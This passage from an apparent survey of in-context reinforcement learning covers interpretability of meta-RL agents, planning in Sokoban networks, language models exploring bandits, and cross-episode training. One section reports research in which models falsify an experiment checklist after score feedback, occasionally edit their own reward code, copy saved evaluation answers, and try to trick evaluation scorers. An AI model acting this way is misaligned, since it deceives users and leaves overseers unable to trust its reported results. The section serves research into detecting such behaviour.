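The decoders worked well in the grids, but they worked even better when d was the straight-line distance instead of the number of moves. A reward two squares up and two to the right should have the same value as one four squares straight ahead, because both are four moves away, but their straight-line distances are 2.8 and 4. Fang and Rajan concluded that the decoders were picking up a map of the grid and not a value function. In the mazes, the decoders were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, although the route to it can take 12 moves. Their value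 estimates could not guide the agent from further away.

A model-based learner would plan a path. Transformers can do this in several ways, but according to Fang and Rajan, all of them require the network to retrieve the states between its position and the goal when it decides. They measured how much each remembered step affected the decision and found that steps near the current position and near the goal mattered, while those in between had little or no influence. The network's decisions also did not get worse when they stopped the query from attending to memories of the intermediate states.

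The two tests do not fully rule out stored values or planning. A linear decoder can miss values that the network stores in another form. The planning tests apply only to the moment of decision, so the network could have worked out part of the route earlier, while reading the recording. Fang and Rajan think it did something like this in the mazes.

### An angle and a set of tagged memories

For the grids they propose the following procedure:

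1. While reading, the network connects neighbouring steps into a map of the grid.
2. It computes the angle from the query state to the goal.
3. It moves in that direction.

A decoder could read the query state's position from the second layer to within one square, and could also read the angle to the goal accurately. Hiding memories near the query or the goal from the second layer made decisions worse, while hiding them from the first or third did not. The procedure also explains the shortcuts, since an agent that follows a direction can cross squares it has not seen. The procedure should fail in a grid with inner walls, but the test grids had none.

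In the full tree maze, the best move is down to the left or right in only six places, all on the route from the root to the reward. Almost everywhere else it is to go up. The proposed procedure takes advantage of this:

1. While reading, the network works backwards from the reward to the root and tags the memories that lie on this route.
2. At a query, it checks for a tagged memory of the current place and goes up if there is none.
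3. If there is one, it reads the direction from that memory.

The output did not change when the researchers let the last layer attend only to memories of the current place that were on the route. It got worse when the layer could attend only to memories off the route. Decoders could also identify which memories were on the route. They became accurate in earlier layers for memories of places closest to the reward and farthest from it, and in later layers for those at intermediate distances, where the network has to combine more steps to determine whether a memory is on the route.

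Tagging a route backwards resembles part of a search, but the network had no alternative routes to compare, because a tree has only one route between any two places. The training labels came from the best policy for each maze, and the network could reproduce them with a rule that suits this family of mazes.

The difference from the TD network may come from the training tasks. All the grids had the same layout, and Wang and colleagues found no TD learning when the transition probabilities stayed the same. Fang and Rajan say other settings may produce more typical planning. Their main analysis used the best of several trained networks for each kind of task, but some of the maze findings also held for a six-layer network.

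### Prediction errors in Llama

The networks described so far are small, and researchers trained them specifically to learn from rewards. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) looks for the same algorithm in Llama 3 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model.

Llama represents each piece of text as 8,192 numbers, and a single number often contributes to several unrelated concepts. Demircan and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express these numbers as features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then compared the features with the prediction errors that a Q-learning program would have made.

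In the first experiment, Llama chose left or right twice in each episode and received a reward that depended on both choices. It often learned the best choices, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. Q-learning described Llama's choices better than a rule that considers only immediate rewards or one that repeats past actions. The feature that best matched the prediction error, in the 34th of the model's 80 blocks, had a correlation of 0.58 with it, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Selecting the best match from many features tends to make a correlation look stronger than it is.

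The intervention is better evidence. When the researchers set this feature to zero, Llama earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Removing the feature with the lowest correlation in the same block did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning. Setting the first feature to a negative value also made later features match both values and errors less closely.

In the second experiment, Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning agent in a grid, and its predictions were better when the rewards in the text were real than when they were random. Removing four features that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the agent's prediction errors made Llama's predictions clearly worse, while removing four control features made little difference. But Llama was predicting another learner's moves, so the features may represent that agent's errors rather than any learning of Llama's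 own.

The third experiment had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 connected points and predicted the next point. TD learning can also estimate how often each point will come up later. One of Llama's features had a correlation of 0.60 with the errors of a TD learner making these estimates. The strongest correlation with simple surprise at the next point was 0.18. Removing a matching feature reduced Llama's prediction accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

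The experiments show that Llama's performance depends on features that resemble prediction errors. They do not show that Llama uses these features to update values, as TD learning does, because nobody traced how the model computes or uses them. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also note that they trained separate autoencoders for each task and tested only one model this way.

### Planning in Sokoban

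The clearest evidence of learned planning comes from networks that do not learn new tasks in context. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues showed in 2019 that a recurrent network can learn to play the game very well through ordinary model-free training. The network runs its three layers three times before each move, and it solves more levels when given extra time to compute at the start. The rules never change and the whole board is visible, so the network has no hidden task to discover.

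*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) tests whether a recurrent network trained to play the box-pushing game Sokoban plans. The paper defines planning as forming sequences of future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on the result. The researchers trained linear decoders to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Decoders that used the network's activations did far better than decoders that used the board itself.

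Together, the decoded pushes formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some examples the network started with an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. These examples are the main evidence that it evaluates its plans. The decoded plans also became more accurate when the network had extra time.

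Bush and colleagues then changed the network's plans in levels they had built with a short and a long solution, where the network normally takes the short one. They altered its activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the first step towards the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, compared with how often it did so after changes of similar size in random directions.

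| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Random change | Box goes the long way | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network therefore acts on these plans, but it is less clear whether it also searches. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguished having a plan, a sequence of future actions, from searching, which means generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They were thinking of mesa-optimizers and wanted to learn how networks represent their objectives.

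Their decoder predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They found that the network sometimes walks in circles before an irreversible move, and that its plan changes 60% faster then than at other times. But they could not decode a value for each plan, and the network's use of extra time did not match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search explicitly.

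A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, described the mechanism in more detail. The researchers read the plan directly from individual channels of the network. Each channel is a map of the board, and many mark the squares from which a box or the agent will move in one direction. Erasing the stored contents of 59 such channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

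The weights that connect these channels extend a route one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights pass back along the route, erasing its last few steps so that a different route can form. When two routes conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other. To test this account, the researchers multiplied the connecting weights by 1.4. The network then solved a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They found similar channels and weights in four other networks trained from different starting points.

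This mechanism comes close to the 2024 definition of search, which allows for incomplete plans and rough evaluation. Routes form, compete and disappear when they hit obstacles. But the researchers have not shown that a route's activation strength measures the quality of the plan, so it is unclear whether the network chooses plans by their value.

### How few networks anyone has opened

The Sokoban network meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning. It is also the best candidate here for a mesa-optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues defined the term, because it builds and discards possible routes and has channels that mark the targets. Fang and Rajan's network does not appear to search when it makes decisions.

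The TD networks are harder to classify. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer, and a network that runs TD learning improves an implicit set of weights in a similar way. If that makes it a mesa-optimizer, its objective is to predict reward accurately, and it takes no actions to obtain reward. The available evidence does not settle whether Llama is a mesa-optimizer.

These findings come from only a few networks. The Sokoban network from the 2024 study has 1.29 million parameters. AdA has 353 million, but its developers did not analyse its internal workings. The belief-state studies of recurrent agents examined what the agents' memories contain but not how the agents turn those contents into actions. None of the studies in this section found search inside a network that also learns a new task from reward in its context.

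## Language models that learn from reward in their context

Llama 3, which has features that resemble prediction errors, often found the best choices in a simple game, although nobody had trained it to learn from rewards in its input. RL², AdA and the distilled transformers were trained to do this on many tasks, whereas a general language model first learns to predict text. Some of that text shows people trying something, seeing the result and trying again, so a model could learn to do the same by imitation, much as algorithm distillation trains a model to learn by imitating records of learning.

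### Bandits described in words

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave bandit problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 without further training. Each prompt described a row of buttons and listed the results so far. The model chose a button, and a program drew the reward. In the main version, the best of five buttons gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4, and the model had 100 choices.

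The researchers looked for runs in which the model never pulled the best arm in the last 50 pulls. They call this a suffix failure. More time is unlikely to help such a player, because it gets no new evidence about the arm it ignores. The greedy rule, which tries every arm once and then always picks the one with the highest average, shows how this happens. If the best arm loses its first pull and some other arm wins its first, the best arm's average stays at 0 while the other's can never fall that low. The rule then never goes back to the best arm. The probability of this is

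0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴) ≈ 0.35

and other unlucky sequences brought the failure rate to 48% in simulations. In the table, a reward of 0 corresponds to always pulling a worse arm and 1 to always pulling the best one.

| Player | Suffix failures | Median reward |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.47 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.55 |
| Greedy rule | 48% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 0% | 0.47 |

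With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had a higher median reward than Thompson sampling but failed in half its runs. In some runs it settled on the best arm almost at once, and in others it hardly ever pulled it. Each GPT-4 figure comes from only ten runs of 100 pulls, too few to show the problem in the reward. When the researchers extended the runs with the basic prompt to 500 pulls, more than 60% had suffix failures and the reward fell well below that of the standard algorithms.

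The researchers tried ten GPT-4 set-ups. Seven had suffix failures, and two avoided them only by spreading their pulls almost evenly over all the arms until the end. The one that worked combined a hint to balance exploring and exploiting, a request to reason step by step, and a summary of how often each arm had been pulled and its average reward. Over 200 pulls, the failure rate was 3% with the summary and 12% when the raw list of results replaced it.

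For a bandit, that summary is the belief state. GPT-4 explored well when a program had already computed what RL² learns to track in its hidden state. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that such a summary may be hard to write for more complex tasks. They could not determine why the other set-ups failed. Some looked too greedy and others seemed to spread their choices too evenly, but judgments about single decisions changed with the history the model was given.

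### Bandits after GPT-4

Later tests show that exploration depends heavily on the model and the prompt. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that explicit instructions to explore lowered regret considerably. In *TextBandit* (2025), small open models received bandit feedback in plain language and had to answer without reasoning first.

| Model | Share of pulls on the best arm |
|---|---|
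| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.6% |
| Phi-2 | 25.4% |

The smaller Qwen model did far better than the larger one. The models often stuck with an option they had happened to choose early, even when it was not the best. Such a model can still score very well if its early choice was lucky, so the 89.2% alone is not enough to conclude that Qwen3-4B explores.

*When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that language models trained on some bandits reached regret comparable to UCB and Thompson sampling on others. The paper also describes an emerging bias towards exploitation and questions whether low average regret is a sign of robust exploration. *DORA Explorer* (April 2026) still counts suffix failures to evaluate a way of improving exploration without training.

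### Giving a model its own answers with scores

In a bandit, the model only has to name an arm. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, tried open-ended tasks. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The prompt contains the task, the model's earlier answers with a number labelled "Reward" after each, and an instruction.
2. The model writes a new answer.
3. A program, or the same model with a different prompt, scores the answer.
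4. The answer and its score go into the next prompt.

In one version, the instruction alternates each round between asking for an answer unlike all the earlier ones and asking for one that would earn more reward. In the other version, the model chooses which kind of answer to give.

One test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 played, and a second copy of GPT-4.1 scored each step from 0 to 3 according to whether 24 was still within reach. In an example prompt from the paper, the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. The recorded answer adds 9 and 10 to get 19, subtracts 13 to get 6, and adds 4 to get 10. The first two steps earned 3 points each and the last earned 0. A model that keeps the first two steps but then multiplies 6 by 4 gets 24.

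The table shows the share of 100 such problems that each method solved at least once in 50 attempts. It also shows the average best score in ScienceWorld, a set of 30 simulated science experiments. GPT-4.1 mini attempted the experiments, and the environment itself supplied the reward, up to 100.

| Method | Game of 24 | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, best one counts | 49% | 75 |
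| Reflexion (the model writes a reflection on each attempt) | 44% | 74 |
| Self-Refine (the model writes itself feedback) | 47% | 83 |
| Scores in the prompt, alternating instructions | 90% | 88 |
| Scores in the prompt, model chooses | 84% | 87 |

In the Game of 24 results, a method counts as successful if any of its attempts is correct, so someone using it would still need a way to recognize the correct one.

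The researchers then removed parts of the method. Results got worse when they set every reward to zero or when they kept only the last three attempts in the prompt. A version that asked for a different answer each time without showing any reward did significantly worse than the full method, even when only the best attempt so far counted. The gain therefore doesn't come just from producing many varied answers. A version that always asked for a higher-scoring answer did about as well as the full method, so the instruction to explore was not essential.

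Song and colleagues call their evidence a "duck test" because the model behaves as a reinforcement learning algorithm would. It improves with reward and a long memory, and gets worse if either is removed. But a model that used reward only to find its best earlier answer, then edited the weak part, would pass the same test without estimating values or planning what to find out. The bandit experiments are a stricter test of exploration, because a player sometimes has to choose an arm that currently looks worse.

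Stronger evidence of learning comes from a task that asked the model for abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, which it could not have remembered. Over 200 rounds, the model's answers contained a growing share of the real abstract's wording, while independent attempts and Reflexion soon stopped improving. This measure, called recall, does not penalize extra words, so longer answers could account for some of the gain.

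The advantage was smaller on competition mathematics. Qwen3-32B solved 46.7% of problems from AIME, an American contest, with scores in the prompt, 43.3% with Self-Refine and 22.5% with neither. When the same model could reason at length before answering, Self-Refine scored slightly higher, 83.3% against 80%. Song and colleagues write that their method consistently beat the others, but their results include several ties and two narrow losses.

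They also examined attention heads in Qwen3-32B, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier text to use. In 597 of 2,048 heads (29%), attention to an answer correlated with its reward, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Some heads attended more to good answers and others more to bad ones. The researchers did not report switching these heads off, so the correlations do not show that the heads cause the improvement. Demircan and colleagues' intervention on Llama is better evidence on that point, though for a simpler task.

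### Training a language model across attempts

Another response to poor exploration is to train for it, as Duan and colleagues did with RL². The method that Jiang and colleagues developed, LaMer, applies the lifetime objective to a language model in these steps:

1. The model attempts a task. If it succeeds, the lifetime ends.
2. If it fails, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt.
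3. The task starts again from the same initial state, with the earlier attempts and reflections in the prompt. The model gets up to three attempts.
4. The training computes a return for every action that includes rewards from later attempts.
5. The training compares eight such lifetimes on the same task and adjusts the weights so that actions with better returns than the others become more likely.

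The return for step t of attempt n is

G(n, t) = g(n, t) + ∑ₘ γᵐ⁻ⁿ g(m, 0),  m = n + 1, n + 2, …

where g(n, t) is the discounted reward from that step to the end of the same attempt, and g(m, 0) is the whole return of a later attempt m. With γ = 0.6, a useful click in a lost game of Minesweeper gets 0.6 of the credit for a win in the next game. Reflections earn credit too, from the reward in the attempt that follows them.

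For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on 24 separately scored attempts per task, the same amount of data as eight lifetimes of three attempts each. The table shows how often each model had succeeded by its first, second and third attempt.

| Task | Training | Attempt 1 | By attempt 2 | By attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Separate attempts | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | Lifetimes | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
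| Minesweeper | Separate attempts | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Minesweeper | Lifetimes | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | Separate attempts | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop | Lifetimes | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

The final gains were 19 percentage points on Minesweeper and 14 on Webshop, the shopping site, but the paper's abstract swaps the two figures. After losing its first game of Minesweeper, the lifetime-trained model won the second about 40% of the time, compared with about 6% for the other model. Separate training had made the other model's behaviour nearly fixed, so it tended to repeat its mistakes.

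On Minesweeper and Webshop, the lifetime-trained model did worse on its first attempt. This fits the idea that it gives up some early success to gain information, but it also trained on only a third as many first attempts, which could explain part of the drop.

The discount factor determines whether the trade is worthwhile. If a win in the first game is worth 1, the Minesweeper results give the lifetime-trained model an average return of about 0.60 and the other model 0.54 with γ = 0.6. With γ = 0.2 the returns are 0.49 and 0.53, so training would favour the model that hardly learns from failure. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a factor of about 0.9 worked best for Minesweeper, and intermediate values such as 0.6 worked best for the other two tasks.

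The model also did better when the prompt kept its reflections and dropped the record of its attempts. Its success rate on Minesweeper was 80.5% with only the reflections, 74.4% with both, and 69.5% with only the record. As with GPT-4 on the bandits, a short summary was more useful than the raw history, but here the model had learned to write the summary itself.

To test transfer, the researchers trained a model on four kinds of household task in a text-based simulation and tested it on two others. It succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% after ordinary training, and on 50.2% of tasks with two objects to place, compared with 36.0%. The new tasks resemble the old ones, which included heating and cleaning objects.

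*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* has less overlap between training and test tasks. Its method, ORBIT, trains a model on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, and the paper then tests the model on Maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The model has three attempts at each task and always keeps the full record of them. Its reward is the number of successful attempts, with no discount across attempts and no credit for partial progress.

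A trained 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2, a much more capable model overall, on the two test games. This is better evidence of a general ability to learn from attempts than a gain on familiar games would be, although two games is a small sample. The model's 32,000-token context limit kept lifetimes to three attempts, so it is unclear whether the improvement would continue over dozens.

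*MAGE* trains agents in repeated games against a varied population of opponents, and the agents also won more often against opponents they had not met before.

### Learning to exploit a flawed score

A model that learns from its score can also learn to exploit weaknesses in the score. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested this on OpenAI models trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. They used tasks, taken from earlier work at Anthropic, in which a model can earn a high reward only by doing something its user did not want.

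In one of these tasks, the user asks the model to check whether everything on a checklist for an expensive experiment is done. Some items that were the model's job are not done. The model earns a reward of 1 if it edits the checklist to look complete, and −1 otherwise. After a low reward, the researchers showed the model its score, asked it to reflect on how to do better and let it try again with its earlier attempts, scores and reflections still in its context.

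GPT-4o mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 separate attempts, and GPT-4o did so in 0.2% of them. With scores and reflection, GPT-4o mini falsified it in 2% of runs, and other models did so in up to 97%. Extra tries alone cannot explain the increase. Even if GPT-4o mini's true rate per attempt were 0.03%, about the highest rate consistent with no falsifications in 10,000 attempts, ten independent tries would succeed in only 0.3% of runs. The more capable models found the strategy more often and in fewer rounds.

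The experiment shows that models that behave safely in a single attempt may not do so with repeated feedback. It does not show how often a model would cheat if honest work could also earn a high score, because honest work could not earn one here. The models received the score and the request to reflect together, so either could have contributed. The most extreme task required a model to edit the code that computes its reward, and no model did this from in-context feedback alone.

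Training can make what a model has learned in its context permanent. McKee-Reid and colleagues collected high-scoring attempts from GPT-4o mini and fine-tuned it on them, one task after another. In two of three training runs that used attempts made with feedback, the model later edited its own reward function, though very rarely. It never did so after training on single attempts, but two of those three runs stopped early for lack of successful examples. ORBIT's developers limited its reward to complete successes partly to prevent such exploitation.

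Newer models vary widely in how often they exploit a score. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents tasks with tools and counts how often they take an illegitimate shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest, 13.9%. GPT-4o's rate was 0.9%. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by further reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3, which had a rate of 0.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats this pair as suggestive evidence that such training encourages exploits, but warns against using comparisons between models to infer that exploitation grows with scale.

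These tasks do not repeatedly show the agent its score and ask it to improve, so a rate of 0% on them does not rule out the behaviour that McKee-Reid and colleagues found. Agents in a loop that rewards higher scores still exploit the scoring when they can. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that some agents in such loops found saved results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. They scored 100% on a set of 47 contract-analysis cases, while the same instructions scored 68.1% without access to the files.

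In August 2026, the evaluation organization METR, working with Redwood Research, found that OpenAI's agents behaved as they did in the July incident mainly because they were trying to understand and trick their evaluation's scorer. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes this finding in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

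## Recognising a familiar task or learning a new one

ORBIT trained a language model on five games and tested it on two others, Maze and Mastermind. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* uses these test games because their dynamics and best strategies differ from those of the training games. But the model had probably already read about mazes and Mastermind, so it may have recognized the games instead of learning them. Vaniver called these two possibilities locating a task and learning one. The same doubt applies to every agent so far.

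### How to tell the two apart

Researchers usually test whether an agent can learn a new task by holding back some tasks from training, as Dong and colleagues did with 20 of the 100 goals in Dark Room. This is a weak test, because an agent that knows the room from training only has to find the goal.

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues at Google (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, asked whether a network improves as it sees more examples and whether it can handle unseen tasks. A network that has memorized its training tasks does well on them immediately but fails on others. One that identifies tasks improves with experience, but only on tasks very similar to those in training. A general-purpose learner also improves on significantly different tasks. Some skills transfer without any learning, so a good score on a new task is not enough evidence of it.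 A stricter test changes the task's rewards, dynamics, size or length beyond the training range and checks whether performance still improves with experience.

Suppose a network has trained on only two lines through the origin, with slopes 1 and −1, and is then given points from a line with slope 0.3. A pure recogniser averages the two familiar slopes, weighting each by how well it fits the data. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, allows every slope but favours small ones. The table shows their estimates when every observed point is at x = 1, y = 0.3 and both methods assume a noise variance of 0.25.

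| Points seen | Recognizer's slope | Ridge regression's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The recognizer's error grows from 0.3 to 0.7 as the evidence makes it more confident in the nearest familiar line.

### How many tasks it takes

At Stanford, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, ran a larger version of this comparison. A task was a list w of eight numbers. The transformer read up to 16 examples of inputs x and noisy outputs y = w·x and predicted the next output. The researchers drew M tasks at random and trained only on those. The lowest possible training loss then requires the recognizer's estimate

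ŵ = ∑ᵢ pᵢ wᵢ,  pᵢ ∝ exp(−∑ⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where wᵢ is the i-th training task and σ² is the noise variance. For tasks drawn from the whole range, the best estimate is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X holds the inputs seen so far, y their outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the recognizer and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression and did far better on new tasks, but it no longer reached the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. Ortega and colleagues' theory describes a network that reaches this minimum, and the transformer in this experiment could learn new tasks only because it did not.

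The researchers then gave networks more data without adding tasks. The extra data pushed networks trained on 16,384 tasks or fewer towards the memorized tasks, and those trained on 32,768 or more towards ridge regression. A network with 32,768 tasks saw each one about 3,900 times in the standard training run, so it had plenty of opportunity to memorize them.

A stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, while more layers, wider layers or more numbers per task raised it. A bigger network may therefore need more varied training before it learns a general method. This may be why AdA's largest versions did worse than smaller ones when all their tasks took place in one room.

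Kirsch and colleagues found a similar change in image classification. They made new tasks from pictures of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels with a random matrix and shuffling the labels. A transformer had to learn each task from labelled examples. When trained on few tasks, it memorised them. With more, it learned to identify which task it was seeing, and with 8,192 or more it could learn new ones. After training only on scrambled digits, the transformer saw 99 labelled examples from another dataset and had to classify the next image. It was correct 62% of the time for clothing and 19% for colour photographs, where guessing would give 10%. Ordinary gradient descent on the same examples reached 51% and 15%.

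A recurrent network scored only 25% on the digits. Kirsch and colleagues found that a network's memory size predicted its success better than its number of weights did. RL²'s small hidden state may therefore have limited how general its method could be.

### Training on random worlds

These networks were given their examples, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to find its own. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, applied the same idea to recorded learning histories of PPO. They skipped some of the policies in each history, so that improvement looked faster, and multiplied observations and actions by random matrices to create more tasks. They report that the agents learned in context on simulated control problems outside the training distribution, including balancing a pole on a cart. The slides presenting the work describe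 its results across environments as "early".

*Learning In-Context Decision Making with Synthetic MDPs* trains agents only on data from simple random processes. *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) does this on a much larger scale. Its generator, AnyMDP, produces tasks with 16 to 128 states, five actions, and random transitions and rewards. The most valuable states are exponentially harder to reach by random moves, so an agent has to explore in stages.

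The resulting network, OmniRL, was trained on 512,000 recordings of 12,000 steps each. Like DPT, it learned to predict the best action, but its training data labelled the best action at every step. The recorded actions came from seven kinds of policy, from short-sighted to expert, and the network also received a tag showing which kind had produced each action.

To test the effect of variety, the researchers made four training sets, each with 128,000 recordings from a different number of 16-state tasks. The gain in the table is the percentage by which the prediction loss fell from the start of the context to its lowest point.

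| Training tasks | Gain on training tasks | Gain on new tasks | Steps to an 80% gain on new tasks | Training iterations until new-task gain peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Over 81.0% | 17.9% | Not reached | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | Over 65.4% | 38.0% | Not reached | 14,000 |
| 10,000 | At least 86.6% | 84.4% | 3,900 | 72,000 |
| 128,000 | At least 84.5% | At least 84.8% | 5,100 | 80,000 or more |

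When the network was trained on 10,000 tasks or fewer, it eventually got worse at new tasks as training continued, while still improving on familiar ones. Raventós and colleagues' smaller transformers, when trained on too few tasks, also moved towards the general method and then away from it.

General learning was slower. The network trained on 100 tasks reached an 80% gain on those tasks in 880 steps, while the one trained on 128,000 tasks needed 5,200 steps on its own training tasks. Wang, Shao and colleagues therefore recommend judging such agents at the end of a long context, since a short test favours agents that recognise familiar tasks. Someone whose tasks resemble the training tasks might still prefer that kind of agent. Increasing the number of training tasks from 10,000 to 128,000 also slowed adaptation and hardly improved the gain on new tasks from the same generator.

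A harder test used tasks that did not come from AnyMDP. The next table compares OmniRL with Q-learning and PPO, both tuned for each task, and with a version of OmniRL trained on Garnet, an older generator of random tasks. A score of 0% means random play and 100% means the best possible policy. The brackets show how many episodes each method needed to come within 1% of its own best score.

| New task | Q-learning | PPO | OmniRL | OmniRL trained on Garnet |
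|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-armed bandits | 92.1% (100) | 95.6% (1,200) | 82.5% (103) | 46.6% (33) |
| Dark Room, 10 × 10 | 89% (1,700) | 92.3% (570) | 91.7% (100) | 75.6% (280) |
| Walking past a cliff | 100% (35) | 95.9% (2,700) | 100% (65) | 63% (300) |
| Crossing slippery ice | 96% (10,000) | 95.6% (4,700) | 79.5% (245) | 31.3% (800) |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 90.2% (10,000) | 98.3% (930) | 73.4% (165) | 0% |

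OmniRL usually learned much faster than the conventional algorithms but often stopped improving at a lower level of performance. The version trained on Garnet scored 99% on new 16-state Garnet tasks but learned nothing about the pendulum, so success on new tasks from one generator is weak evidence of success on tasks from elsewhere.

OmniRL also kept improving past the length of its training recordings. On new AnyMDP tasks with 128 states, it took about 36,000 steps to get close to its best score, three times that length. RL²'s maze agent, by contrast, got slower after the two episodes it had trained for.

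But OmniRL had help from people who knew the tasks. They divided the pendulum's continuous positions and speeds into 60 states and found that the agent needed suitably shaped rewards. OmniRL cannot handle more than 128 states or five actions, so these tests did not include larger environments.

### Adding a rule that works anywhere

RL² transfers poorly to unfamiliar tasks, such as bandits whose arms are no longer linked and Meta-World's new tasks. Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023), in *RL³*, tried to fix this by running an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm alongside the network. The algorithm uses the agent's experience on the current task to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward the agent would get by taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The network receives these estimates and a count of how often the agent has tried each action, along with its usual inputs.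 The estimates start over with each new task.

With enough data, Q-estimates approach the correct values in any Markov decision process, including one unlike the training tasks. The researchers write the best value an agent can achieve, given its beliefs, as

V(belief) = maxₐ Qᵗ(s, a) + ε(history)

where Qᵗ is the estimate after t steps and ε is a correction that shrinks as data accumulates. Early in a task the network still has to work out ε from its history. Later it can simply pick the action with the highest estimate, although nothing forces it to.

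The baseline was an improved RL² with a transformer in place of the recurrent network. On random decision problems like those of Duan and colleagues, RL² and RL³ did about equally well in lifetimes of up to 500 steps. With longer lifetimes, RL³ continued to improve while RL² got worse. The same happened when the test problems had more predictable transitions than the training problems.

RL³'s advantage was clearer in grid worlds with slippery and dangerous tiles. It scored higher than the other agent whether the researchers made obstacles denser, added hazards, moved the goals to the corners or made the agent's moves reliable. With reliable moves, both agents improved and RL³ earned 80% more points, probably because its estimates settle faster when outcomes are predictable. However, RL³ also scored higher on the familiar grids, so its higher scores on the changed ones do not prove that the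 changes hurt it less.

On bandits with an unfamiliar distribution of payouts, the difference was small, at 434.9 against 430.2, with a standard error of 2.8 for each. The method also needs states that can be listed in a table. On the largest grids it doubled the computing time per lifetime, though merging neighbouring tiles in pairs cut the extra time to 10% and kept about 90% of the performance.

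Another approach is to learn an explicit update rule, such as a function that turns gradients into weight changes, and use it to train a new agent on each task. In their slides, Kirsch and colleagues describe generalization as good for such rules and difficult for learning in activations. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared ways of finding these rules in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*. They evolved small neural networks that act as the rule, copied these into other networks or into formulas, and asked a language model to propose rules as code, starting from a hand-written algorithm. They trained most rules on a simulated four-legged robot or four simple arcade games, and included other robots and games in the tests.

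For one component of PPO, the language model's rules did worst on the training tasks and best on new ones, because they stayed close to PPO. An evolved recurrent optimizer did well in training but had overfitted, and the language model's version, which was almost identical to the standard optimizer Adam, did better on new tasks. For a simpler optimizer without recurrence but with many inputs, the language model failed badly and the evolved network did much better. An explicit rule can therefore specialize in its training tasks too. The rule that carried over best was usually close to an algorithm that people already knew to work widely.

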